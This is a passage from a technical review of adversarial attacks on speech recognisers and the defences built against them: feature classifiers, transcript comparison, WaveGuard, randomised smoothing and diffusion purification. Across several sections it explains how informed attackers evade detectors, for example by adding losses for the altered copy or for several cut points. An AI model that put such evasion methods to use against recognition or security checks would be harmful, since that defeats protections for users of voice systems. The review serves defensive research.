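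Room echo is harder still to filter out because it lies above the hearing threshold and within the speech band, and people hear it in almost every indoor recording. Chen and colleagues shape their perturbations to resemble this echo, so a filter that keeps what people can hear also keeps the attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a stricter goal, a recogniser that an attacker could fool only by changing the sound so much that listeners would hear the attacker's words. They leave that to future work.

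## Feature classifiers and transcript comparison, 2018–2023

The white-box commands of 2016 had to be built from scratch and sounded like noise. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) started from an ordinary recording and made a recogniser output any sentence they chose, using changes a listener would barely notice. These perturbations left traces in the sound, and slightly altering the clip usually made them fail. Some later detectors look for the traces. Others alter or cut the clip, or run it through a second recogniser, and check whether the transcript changes.

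### Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser. The recogniser divides the sound into 50 frames a second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, for the space and for a blank symbol. It then merges adjacent repeated symbols and deletes the blanks to get text, so the frames a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". Many frame sequences produce the same text, so the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of every sequence that produces it. The negative logarithm of that sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is also used to train such recognisers.

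For a clip x and a chosen sentence t, the attack solves

minimise |δ|² + c · L(x + δ, t), with the level of δ below a limit τ,

where L is the CTC loss and c sets how much the sentence matters compared with the size of the perturbation. Each time DeepSpeech output exactly t, Carlini and Wagner lowered τ and continued, so the attack ended near the faintest perturbation it could find.

Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the speech recogniser DeepSpeech using 100 clips from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, with ten wrong sentences as targets for each clip. Every attempt succeeded. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 decibels below the peak of the speech, or about 2.8% of its height. This is roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Each extra character in the target raised the perturbation by about 0.1 decibels.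 The attack also worked on five-second clips of classical music, with a perturbation 20 decibels below the music. Making DeepSpeech output nothing was easiest, requiring a perturbation more than 45 decibels below the speech.

The attack took about an hour of computing per clip on a single graphics card, and the clips stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Even when a clip was supplied as a file, random noise too weak to change the transcript of normal speech was enough to remove the attacker's chosen sentence from the transcript.

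Carlini and Wagner also showed how an attacker can overcome this fragility. They used expectation over transformation to make clips that survived random noise, though the perturbation was about 10 decibels louder. With the straight-through approximation, they made clips that survived MP3 compression, with a perturbation about 15 decibels louder. A detector that relies on fragility therefore works against attackers who chose the faintest perturbation available, but other attackers can use a louder one that is more robust.

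### Classifiers trained on acoustic features

In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) treated detection as ordinary classification. They computed 40 MFCCs for each frame of a clip and arranged them in a grid of time against coefficient. A small convolutional network, which slides 2×2 filters across the grid, then labelled the clip as normal or adversarial. They chose small filters hoping to catch small irregularities.

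They built two sets of clips:

- The white-box set contains 900 clips made with the Carlini–Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, and 900 normal clips from Common Voice. The attacked recordings last from one to seven seconds, and the three target sentences also differ in length.
- The black-box set contains 1,800 one-second commands such as "yes" and "stop", attacked with a genetic algorithm, and 1,800 normal ones. A genetic algorithm tries random changes, keeps those that bring the output closer to the target and combines them, so it needs no gradients. The victim was a network that recognises single words.

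The network was more than 98% accurate on the kind of attack it had been trained on, and at least 99.26% accurate when the target sentences were of a length absent from training. It was much less accurate on attacks made by the other method. A network trained on the black-box set labelled 48.76% of the white-box set correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The white-box perturbations were much fainter than the black-box ones, yet the network detected them slightly better. Samizade and colleagues suggest that gradient-based attacks leave a regular pattern, while the genetic algorithm's changes resemble everyday noise. If so, the network detects patterns specific to a particular attack program. But the two sets also differ in their recordings, so the experiment can't fully isolate the effect of the attack method. A network trained only on one-second commands may have failed partly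 because its training data contained no sentences.

In *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, Nielsen and Tan (2022) used the same two datasets to test whether MFCCs were the right features. Speech has little energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation stands out more there, but the Mel scale covers that region with only a few wide bands. Nielsen and Tan reversed the bands, making them narrow at high frequencies and wide at low ones, and left the rest of the MFCC calculation unchanged. They also cut the clips into blocks of about half a second so that the network's inputs were all the same size, whereas Samizade and colleagues had padded every clip to the length of the longest.

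| Trained on | Tested on | Samizade's network, MFCCs (accuracy) | Half-second blocks, MFCCs (AUC) | Half-second blocks, reversed bands (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 99.31% | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| White-box | Black-box | 82.07% | 0.576 | 0.946 |
| Black-box | White-box | 48.76% | 0.527 | 0.672 |
| Black-box | Black-box | 98.42% | 0.983 | 0.991 |

Reversing the bands helped most where MFCCs had failed. It raised the AUC of a network trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones from near chance to 0.946. Training on black-box attacks and testing on white-box ones improved only modestly, to an AUC of 0.672, which is too low for practical use.

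Nielsen and Tan then separated the speech in the white-box clips from the pauses. With reversed bands, the AUC was 0.993 in pauses and 0.944 in speech. Background noise lowered the AUC more, even though they trained and tested each network on the same type and level of noise. The AUC was 0.953 with babble 20 decibels below the speech and 0.654 with babble as strong as the speech. Kitchen noise, whose energy is spread more evenly over the frequencies, lowered it to 0.791 and 0.511 at the same two levels. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so this detector would give a voice assistant in a loud kitchen almost no protection.

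Neither paper tested an attacker who knew about the classifier. Such an attacker could avoid changing the high frequencies and pauses, where the clues lie. The masking attack of Qin and colleagues puts its changes under loud speech, and Roh and colleagues' perturbation lies mostly below 4 kHz, although neither was designed to evade this kind of detector. A white-box attacker can also compute gradients through the classifier and add the classifier's score to the loss.

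Samizade and colleagues trained one network on both sets, and it reached 95.53% on the white-box clips and 96.41% on the black-box ones. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects that detectors of this kind need a separate classifier for each threat, which takes more time and memory. The harder problem is that the defender needs examples of an attack before the classifier can learn it.

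### Comparing part of a clip with the whole

A detector that checks the transcript for consistency needs no examples of attacks. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) relied on the recogniser's use of context. In normal speech, the recogniser gives about the same words for the first half of a recording whether or not the second half follows. The Carlini–Wagner attack optimises the clip as a whole, so the recogniser may not produce the first half of the attacker's chosen sentence from the first half of the clip alone.

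The method transcribes the first part of the clip, such as the first half, and also the whole clip. It then cuts the full transcript to the length of the partial one and computes the word error rate between the two. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSpeech transcribed a normal recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". One word in six differs, an error rate of 17%. An attacked clip came out as "this is an adversarial example" and its first half as "thes on adequate". All three words differ from "this is an", so the rate is 100%.

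When clips were cut in the middle, the AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. Yang and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to tell the same kinds of clips apart directly, but its AUCs were only 0.712 and 0.645. Transcript comparison needs a clip long enough to cut, so they did not try it on one-second commands.

Yang and colleagues tested three attacks designed to evade the detector. Perturbing only the first part of the clip worked in 2% of cases. Attacking the two parts separately and then joining them failed, because the recogniser transcribed each part differently once they were joined. The third attack optimised the whole clip and its first part together. It reduced the AUC to 0.607 when attacker and defender both cut the clip at the middle, but the AUC stayed at 0.889 when the defender chose the cut at random. They concluded that a random cut made the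 method robust.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined the temporal dependency defence along with twelve defences for image classifiers, all from leading conferences, and bypassed all thirteen. They suspected that the temporal dependency tests were faulty because the attacks often failed even with no limit on loudness, which suggested that the attacks were weak.

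Their own attack was close to the third one that Yang and colleagues had tried. It minimised the loss on the whole clip plus the loss on its first part:

L(x + δ, t) + L((x + δ)ₚ, tₚ),

where p marks the first part. The choice of tₚ needs care. If the first part currently gives ten characters, the attack pushes it towards the first ten characters of the chosen sentence, such as "this is an". Pushing it towards whatever the whole clip currently gives would make the two terms conflict, since that text is still wrong during most of the optimisation.

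To deal with a random cut, Tramèr and colleagues optimised for cuts at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the clip at once. As they had hoped, this also covered the points in between. Every clip produced the chosen sentence and fooled the randomised detector. The median perturbation had a peak of 46 steps on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for an undefended recogniser. Evading the detector therefore required a perturbation about one decibel louder.

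Tramèr and colleagues thought that nearly the same attack had failed in 2018 because of an error in the original attack code, which is hard to debug. They could not check because Yang and colleagues had not released that code. Yang and colleagues had thought of the right attack and published its results but still reached the wrong conclusion, which is a warning about adaptive tests in general.

Another attack, described in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), got past temporal dependency although it wasn't designed to. It was meant to help dissidents avoid automatic transcription of their phone calls. The attack splits a sound into components, for example by a Fourier transform, deletes the weakest ones and rebuilds the sound from the rest. People barely need the deleted components, but recognisers depend on them. A search for the smallest deletion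 that causes an error takes at most 15 queries and requires no knowledge of the model. In one case, "no evil" was transcribed as "Kenansville". When 61 people transcribed partly altered audio over the phone, 11% of their transcripts contained a mistake.

Abdullah and colleagues ran 266 attacked clips and 534 normal ones through Google's recogniser and applied the temporal dependency check. The AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. They had assumed an attacker who knew nothing of the detector, so the failure has a different cause from the one that Tramèr and colleagues exploited. The attack is untargeted, so it doesn't have to make the recogniser produce a particular sentence. It probably garbles the first half of a clip in the same way whether or not the second half follows, so the two transcripts of that half match and the check misses the attack.

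The 0.527 figure is also generous because it leaves out a fifth of the attacked clips. Abdullah and colleagues excluded these clips because they produced no text, whether whole or cut, and two empty transcripts match perfectly. The prefix that mutes Whisper would probably evade detection for the same reason, unless the defender treats an empty transcript as suspicious.

### Comparing several recognisers

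Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, borrowed a technique from aircraft software, in which several teams write the same program independently and a monitor compares the results. Their system, MVP-EARS, runs each clip through the recogniser it protects and at least one other, then compares the transcripts. An attack tuned to one recogniser usually leaves the others unaffected. In one example, DeepSpeech 0.1.0 output "a sight for sore eyes", while Google's and Amazon's recognisers output the speaker's real words, "I wish you wouldn't".

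MVP-EARS scores the agreement in three steps:

1. It converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that two spellings of the same sound count as equal.
2. It computes a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair made up of the protected recogniser and one of the others. The measure, Jaro–Winkler similarity, compares the characters of two strings and their order.
3. It passes the similarities to a support vector machine, which labels the clip.

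Zeng and colleagues tested their detection system on 2,400 normal clips and 2,400 adversarial ones. Of the adversarial clips, 1,800 came from the Carlini–Wagner attack and 600 from a black-box attack that could insert only two words. With three additional recognisers (Google's, Amazon's and DeepSpeech 0.1.1), accuracy was 99.88%, and the system wrongly flagged 0.04% of normal clips and missed 0.21% of attacks. With only one additional recogniser, accuracy ranged from 98.92% to 99.71%.

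Unlike the MFCC classifier, the system worked on attacks that were absent from training. This is because its classifier receives only the degree of disagreement between transcripts, and both attacks produce disagreement whatever pattern they leave in the waveform. Zeng and colleagues set a threshold from normal clips alone, allowing up to 5% false alarms, and caught at least 99.83% of all attacks with one additional recogniser.

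The additional recogniser can be similar to the one under attack, but it needs to transcribe normal speech accurately. Adding only DeepSpeech 0.1.1, a minor update of the version under attack, gave a detection accuracy of 99.56%. Adding only Kaldi gave less than 80% because Kaldi made too many mistakes on normal speech.

Transcript comparison depends on attacks not carrying over from one recogniser to another. In 2018 that was a reasonable assumption. Zeng and colleagues tried a published method for fooling two recognisers at once, then their own adaptation of it, and neither worked. Changing one setting in Kaldi stopped attacks made for the original setting. To prepare for attacks that carry over better, they trained a version of their system on invented similarity scores, imitating those of clips that fool some of the recognisers but not all.

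The MVP-EARS evaluation did not include a real attack on several recognisers whose weights the attacker holds. Such an attacker could add up the recognisers' losses, as Tramèr and colleagues did for several cuts. Commercial recognisers make this harder because their weights are secret, but using them as a check means paying for every clip and sending users' speech to another company. MVP-EARS might work better than temporal dependency against the Kenansville attack, since different recognisers are likely to garble a damaged clip in different ways.

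### WaveGuard: comparing a clip with an altered copy

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, needed only one recogniser. Their system transcribes the clip x and an altered copy g(x), and raises an alarm if

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t.

C is the recogniser and t is a threshold. CER, the character error rate, is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The system only has to change the transcripts of attacked clips more than those of normal ones, and doesn't have to recover what the speaker said.

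Hussain and colleagues tried five ways to alter the copy:

- **Quantisation** rounds each sample to one of a small number of levels.
- **Resampling** reduces the clip from 16,000 samples a second to 6,000, which leaves nothing above 3,000 Hz, and then estimates the missing samples by interpolation.
- **Filtering** finds the frequency around which the clip's energy centres and weakens everything above 1.5 times that frequency or below a tenth of it. For a centre at 1,500 Hz, the limits are 2,250 and 150 Hz.
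- **Mel inversion** reduces the clip to a Mel spectrogram with 80 bands and rebuilds a waveform from it. An algorithm has to estimate the missing phase and fine detail.
- **Linear predictive coding** models the voice as a source of sound passing through the throat and mouth. In each window of 25 milliseconds it describes every sample as a weighted sum of the previous 20, plus a remainder. It keeps the weights, which describe the shape of the vocal tract, and replaces the remainder with random noise.

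Quantisation is the simplest, and it removes a small perturbation from some samples but enlarges it in others. With 8 bits, a sample between −1 and 1 can take 256 values, spaced 2/256 or about 0.008 apart. If the perturbation adds 0.001, a sample of 0.0100 becomes 0.0110, both round to 0.0078, and the change disappears. But a sample of 0.0112 becomes 0.0122, which is past the midpoint between two levels, so it rounds to 0.0156 while the original rounds to 0.0078, making the change about eight times larger. In loud speech, where samples fall anywhere between the levels, this happens to about one sample in eight, so the perturbation keeps its strength on average.

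In loud speech, the rounding error disrupts the attack by acting as added noise with a typical size of 0.0023, more than twice that of the perturbation. In pauses, every sample lies within 0.0039 of zero, so all of them round to zero and the perturbation itself vanishes.

Yang and colleagues had already tried rounding on this same grid to clean up attacked clips. On LibriSpeech, it reduced the word error rate of attacked clips, measured against the speaker's real words, from 102.8% to 29.1%, and barely affected normal ones. On the noisier Common Voice recordings, the rate fell only from 95.9% to 70.7% for attacked clips and rose from 27.5% to 42.9% for normal ones. Quantisation can be harsher in a detector such as WaveGuard, which uses the resulting transcripts only for comparison. WaveGuard worked best with 6 bits, a grid four times coarser. In Yang and colleagues' tests, that grid raised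 the error rate on normal LibriSpeech clips from about 3% to 31%, which would be unacceptable in transcripts meant for users.

Hussain and colleagues tested the five alterations on 100 Common Voice clips for each of four attacks. Every alteration had an AUC of at least 0.99 against the Carlini–Wagner attack and Qin and colleagues' masked attack. Against Qin and colleagues' version for simulated rooms, quantisation had an AUC of 0.93 and the others had 1.00. That version still works after echo is added, but apparently not after these other changes. Altering a clip took between 0.001 and 0.8 seconds, while DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds to transcribe it.

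A universal perturbation designed only to garble the transcript was harder to detect, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.97. Hussain and colleagues explain that such an attack stays closer to the original words than one that forces an unrelated sentence. The same weakness could matter for targeted attacks that change only a few characters. If an attacker turned "lock the door" into "unlock the door", and WaveGuard's alteration of the audio removed the perturbation completely, the two transcripts would differ by two characters out of 15, a CER of 0.13. WaveGuard's thresholds for DeepSpeech ranged from 0.32 to 0.48, so it would miss the attack. The test sentences, such as "browse to evil dot com", had nothing in common with the original speech, which is the easiest case for a detector that compares transcripts.

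### How much louder an informed attacker has to be

To evade WaveGuard, an attacker needs a clip that is transcribed as the chosen sentence both before and after the alteration. Hussain and colleagues added together the losses for the two transcriptions and lowered the limit on the perturbation by a fifth after each success. They used the straight-through approximation for quantisation and filtering, and wrote differentiable versions of the other three alterations.

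The table shows the results on DeepSpeech. The second column gives the AUC against the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. The next two columns give the average peak of the informed attacker's perturbation, first in steps of a 16-bit sample and then relative to the peak of the speech. An AUC below 0.5 means attacked clips gave more consistent transcripts than normal ones.

| Alteration | AUC, unaware attacker | Peak of perturbation | Relative to speech | AUC, informed attacker |
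|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation, 6 bits | 0.99 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 1.00 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| | | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 |
| | | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| | | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 |
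| | | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

Filtering detected the ordinary attack perfectly, but an informed attacker could evade it by making the perturbation about one decibel louder, the same as for temporal dependency. Quantisation and resampling required increases of 9 and 13 decibels, while Mel inversion and linear predictive coding required about 30 and 29. Hussain and colleagues' explanation is that the last two keep only what matters for understanding speech, so a perturbation has to change something a listener would notice to survive. Like Dompteur, these two defences therefore make attacks audible but don't prevent them. Hussain and colleagues prefer Mel inversion for products that people use directly, because it caught the most attacks when they allowed almost no false alarms.

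Amplifying an ordinary perturbation did not help the attacker. Hussain and colleagues took clips made for an undefended DeepSpeech and raised the perturbation to a peak of 8,000. Detection with either Mel inversion or linear predictive coding still had an AUC of 0.99, because the altered copy was never transcribed as the attacker's chosen sentence.

How strong these two alterations appear depends on how good the attack was, and there are signs that it could have been better. Hussain and colleagues first attacked linear predictive coding with the straight-through approximation. The detector caught every clip, even when they raised the perturbation limit to 16,000, which made the perturbation louder than the speech. That result alone would have made the defence look unbreakable, but a perturbation of 2,167 broke it when they used proper gradients.

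With a limit of 500 against Mel inversion, even the better attack produced the chosen sentence from only 34% of the unaltered clips, although a peak of 81 is enough when the attacker has no other goal. The two losses evidently competed, and the attack weighted them equally and ran for a fixed 5,000 steps. A longer or better balanced attack might succeed at a lower level, so the 30 decibels are best treated as an upper bound on what an attacker would need to add.

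Measurements of how much quantisation hinders an attacker have differed widely. In 2018, Yang and colleagues attacked their own 8-bit rounding defence by changing samples in whole quantisation steps, and their perturbations on Common Voice were 26 decibels louder than without the defence. In 2021, Hussain and colleagues attacked a coarser quantiser with perturbations only 9 decibels louder than without it, even though their adversarial clips had to be transcribed as the chosen sentence both before and after quantisation.

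WaveGuard also assumes a system whose output is a transcript, and it later failed on audio language models.

### Detectors that read the recogniser's probabilities

A transcript records only the recogniser's final choice. The probabilities behind it also show how close the decision was, and some detectors use them. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of symbol i. If a frame gives 97% to one letter and 3% to another, the entropy is 0.19 bits. An even split between the two gives 1 bit, although the recogniser may output the same letter in both cases.

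Recognisers can be expected to be uncertain about attacked clips, because an attacker who wants the faintest possible perturbation stops as soon as the recogniser outputs the chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner built this into an improved loss, which drops to zero for a frame once the wanted symbol is more probable than any other. The loss lowered the average perturbation from −31 to −38 decibels, and it does not reward making the recogniser any more confident.

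*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) used the uncertainty in a recogniser's output to detect attacks. The recogniser was small, trained on about 8,000 recordings of spoken digits. The experiments tested a single network and several ways of combining multiple predictions for the same sound. One method averaged the outputs of five networks trained from different starting points. Another, dropout, switched off random parts of one network and averaged the outputs of 100 such variants. Recognising ten words is much easier than open dictation, so this work is a proof of concept. DistriBlock, a detector from 2023, also uses a recogniser's output distribution.

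Reading probabilities takes less computation than transcribing twice if one network is enough, and it can catch an attack whose transcript looks plausible. But it relies on the attacker adding no more distortion than the false transcript requires. Carlini and Wagner's noise-resistant clips started from perturbations that made DeepSpeech highly confident in the false sentence, and those clips had about 10 decibels more distortion. The same approach should hide an attack from a detector that looks for low confidence. If the detector also flags unusually high confidence, a white-box attacker can aim for a normal level, since entropy is differentiable and can be included in the loss. Tramèr and colleagues describe a more general method that worked against many detectors of adversarial images. The attacker picks an ordinary input that already gives the wanted output, then adjusts the attacked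 input until it produces matching activations inside the network.

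## Denoisers and diffusion models, 2020–2026

A detector can only reject an attacked clip, which leaves the user without a transcript. Purification tries to remove the perturbation and keep the speech. This is harder than detection, because the recogniser has to transcribe the speaker's real words from the cleaned audio. A purifier also processes every harmless clip, so any damage it does affects all users.

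### Training a network to remove noise

Speech enhancement is an obvious defence to try first. Engineers train a network on pairs of noisy and clean recordings until it can turn the noisy version into the clean one. A 2020 proposal applied a U-Net to adversarial speech. A U-Net compresses a signal in stages and then rebuilds it, with direct links that carry fine detail from each compression stage to the matching rebuilding stage. However, a network trained to remove traffic noise may not remove an optimised perturbation.

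Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on speaker recognition, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Attackers make these perturbations much as they do for speech recognisers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the system rejects the right speaker as often as it accepts a wrong one. The table gives results for male speakers, and its last column compares the energy of the original speech with the energy of the remaining difference from it.

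| Treatment of the attacked clips | Equal error rate | Speech relative to remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.74% | 31.2 dB |
| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 56.63% | 31.3 dB |
| Denoiser trained on attacked clips | 30.67% | 35.1 dB |
| Added random noise | 13.03% | 23.9 dB |
| Clean speech, for comparison | 1.21% | – |

The denoiser trained on ordinary noise had almost no effect. Its training noise was 28 to 36 decibels below the speech, about as faint as the perturbation, so it failed because of the perturbation's structure, not its loudness. Training on attacked clips nearly halved the error rate but requires examples of the attack.

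Some perturbations were easier to remove. A denoiser trained on clips whose perturbations a network had produced in a single pass lowered the error rate from 18.62% to 1.31%. Chen and colleagues removed perturbations almost completely, but only by training the attacking network and the remover together. Joint training could suit people who disguise their own recordings and want to restore them later, but a real attacker would not take part in it.

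Adding random noise worked better than either denoiser, although it made the waveform less like the original. Randomised smoothing and diffusion purification both build on this effect.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing was developed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed version,

g(x) = the label k for which P(f(x + η) = k) is largest,

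where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every sample. In practice, the defender runs f on many noisy copies of x and takes the most common answer. If a perturbation δ is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of x and of x + δ are nearly the same collection of sounds, so the vote comes out the same however the attacker found δ.

Unlike most defences, this one comes with a proof, which Cohen and colleagues gave in 2019. Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then no perturbation smaller than

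R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared sample changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is 0.01 × 2.33 = 0.0233. In a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, a perturbation that changes every sample by the same amount stays below R if that amount is at most 0.00018, or 6 steps of a 16-bit sample. In a ten-second clip, the limit is about 2 steps. Many of the attacks in earlier sections used 30 steps or more.

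The guarantee has other limits. It ensures only that the answer will not change, which is of little use if the original answer was wrong. It holds only with high probability, because the defender estimates p from a finite number of copies. It also doesn't cover a change of accent or added echo, because these alter the waveform far more than R allows.

Transcripts pose a further problem because a recogniser can output any sentence. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) report that with noise 15 decibels quieter than the speech, 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts, so a vote between whole sentences had no winner. They voted on individual words instead, using ROVER, a tool that the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the outputs of several recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts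 in time and picks the most common word at each position. From "look the front door", "lock a front door" and "lock the fond door", it would produce "lock the front door", which matches none of the three. The proof for classifiers does not apply to this vote, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

The next table shows word error rates for the recogniser DeepSpeech2, which scores 9.7% on the same clean recordings without added noise.

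| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Vote between 100 whole transcripts | 27% | 69% |
| Word vote over 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| Noise-reduction filter, then word vote | 14% | 26% |
| Recogniser fine-tuned on noisy speech, then word vote | 9% | 12% |

Voting helped, but training the recogniser on noisy speech helped more. The conventional filter in the fourth row, which dates from 1996, worked better than a neural enhancement model, probably because that model was trained to remove real-world sounds rather than Gaussian noise.

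Olivier and Raj attacked their defence using the straight-through approximation for the filter and averaging the gradients over 16 draws of noise. The attacker needed perturbations ten times larger (20 decibels louder) to make their best model output even part of a chosen sentence. The main drawback is that the recogniser must run 16 times for each clip. The loss of accuracy is probably smaller today, because recognisers have become more tolerant of random noise, as Whisper was in Prescott and colleagues' control experiment.

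### AudioPure: adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the noise in a noisy recording. By starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, it can generate new speech. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used such a model as a purifier called AudioPure. It starts from the attacked clip with a small amount of noise added:

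1. AudioPure computes xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z, where x is the incoming clip, z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and n is the number of noise steps. The factor ᾱₙ is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₙ), and the small numbers β set how much noise each step adds.
2. The diffusion model estimates the noise in xₙ, removes some of it and adds back a smaller random amount. It repeats this until it has undone all n steps.
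3. The unchanged recogniser or classifier receives the result.

The added noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, and the model then restores natural speech. The model trains only on clean speech, so it needs no examples of attacks.

The defender's main decision is how many noising steps, n, to apply. Suppose β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.05 over 50 steps. After one step, ᾱ₁ is 0.9999, so the speech keeps almost all its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.0001 = 0.01, or 328 quantization levels in 16-bit audio. The standard deviation rises to 0.035 after two steps and 0.058 after three. The noise from a single step is therefore about eleven times stronger than a perturbation limited to 30 levels. The defender needs enough noise to stop the attack, but too much also hides the speech, and the model then has to reconstruct what was lost.

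Wu and colleagues also tried purifying the spectrogram as an image, but this protected the classifier less than purifying the waveform did. Image models also need inputs of a fixed size, while recordings vary in length. Even on the waveform, the settings borrowed from image purification left audible noise, so the team had to reduce the randomness in the reverse steps.

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on the recognition of short spoken commands, where a classifier picks one word from a small set. Their adaptive attack computed full gradients through the reverse steps instead of treating those steps as the identity. They also tested an expectation-over-transformation attack. Accuracy under attack was up to 20 percentage points higher than with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked examples. When they combined AudioPure with randomised smoothing, the share of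 clips with a provably stable and correct answer was more than 5 points higher than for the alternatives. These results are weak evidence about dictation, because a purifier can blur much more detail before "yes" and "stop" become confusable than it can before dictated words do.

### How much the denoising contributes

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AudioPure with and without its denoising half. Speaker verification checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. Without a defence, the equal error rate was 1.25% on clean clips and 69.35% on attacked ones.

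| Noise steps | Full AudioPure: clean | Attacked | Time | Noise only: clean | Attacked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% | 0.078 | 2.80% | 4.05% | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.70% | 0.133 | 4.15% | 4.90% | 0.007 |
| 3 | 6.40% | 7.00% | 0.212 | 5.70% | 5.95% | 0.007 |

One diffusion step was enough, and more steps only made the system worse at recognising voices. The diffusion model contributed almost nothing beyond the effect of the noise, although it took most of the computing time.

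This finding appeared to reverse when attackers knew the defence. They raised the error rate to 41.60% against plain noise but only to 10.40% against AudioPure. Yet after one step, AudioPure's output was about as distorted as the plain noisy clip, with signal-to-distortion ratios of 12.49 and 12.42 decibels respectively. If the denoiser barely changes the audio, it is unclear how it could stop three-quarters of the attacks that defeat plain noise. The attack may have been weaker against AudioPure simply because the gradients through the denoiser were misleading. Running the clips made against plain noise through AudioPure would easily test this, since it amounts to an attack that treats the denoiser as the identity function.

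Bai and colleagues concluded that a better choice of noise could replace the denoiser. Their predictor network computes a noise signal from each clip, and the system mixes that signal with ordinary random noise and adds the mixture to the speech. In training, they rewarded the network when the treated clip still matched the speaker's original recording, for both clean and attacked clips. The training therefore requires attacked examples, unlike AudioPure's.

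With two noise steps, the predictor had an equal error rate of 2.40% on clean clips, 4.10% under ordinary attacks and 9.35% under adaptive attacks, which were designed against it. The last figure is only about one percentage point lower than AudioPure's, so the gain is mostly in speed. The predictor took 0.014 seconds per second of audio, compared with 0.050 for AudioPure on the same hardware. A simpler variant added the learned noise at full strength, without the diffusion model's weighting. Its error rate under adaptive attack was 53.30%, worse than with plain noise, so learning the noise was not enough to make the defence robust.

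### Longer recordings and purifying only suspicious clips

WavePurifier (2024) extended diffusion purification from single words to longer speech. It works on the spectrogram and purifies separate frequency bands on different schedules, which takes three diffusion passes. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared this schedule with a single uniform pass of the same diffusion model. They tested both as defences for three deepfake detectors, which separate synthetic voices from real ones. The band schedule was slightly worse for two detectors and slightly better for the third. Deepfake detectors rely on faint traces of synthesis that a speech recogniser can ignore, so WavePurifier may still be worthwhile for transcription.

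Strong purification also removes those traces, which makes a fixed purification strength awkward. Kayhan and Yan's own system purifies each clip lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes. If the score changes more than it normally does for harmless clips, the system purifies the clip strongly. Otherwise the detector gets the original. For one detector, AASIST, this lowered the equal error rate under a standard gradient attack from 61.92% to 4.25%, compared with 9.17% for uniform purification. The error rate on clean clips rose only from 1.17% to 1.83%.

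The system flagged 93.0% of attacked clips for AASIST, but only 33.3% when the attacker knew about the check. Those attackers kept the shift in score just below the threshold, so most of their clips skipped the strong purification. The error rate rose to 25.00%, while rounding the samples, one of the simplest defences in the comparison, kept it to 16.67%. The attack treated the purifier as the identity function and averaged over only eight draws of noise. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do better.

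Computing time is also an obstacle. On a workstation graphics card, the light pass took about 6 seconds per recording and the strong pass took 42. Harmless recordings took 8.2 seconds on average, which is too slow for a conversation.

### Attacks that resynthesise the speech

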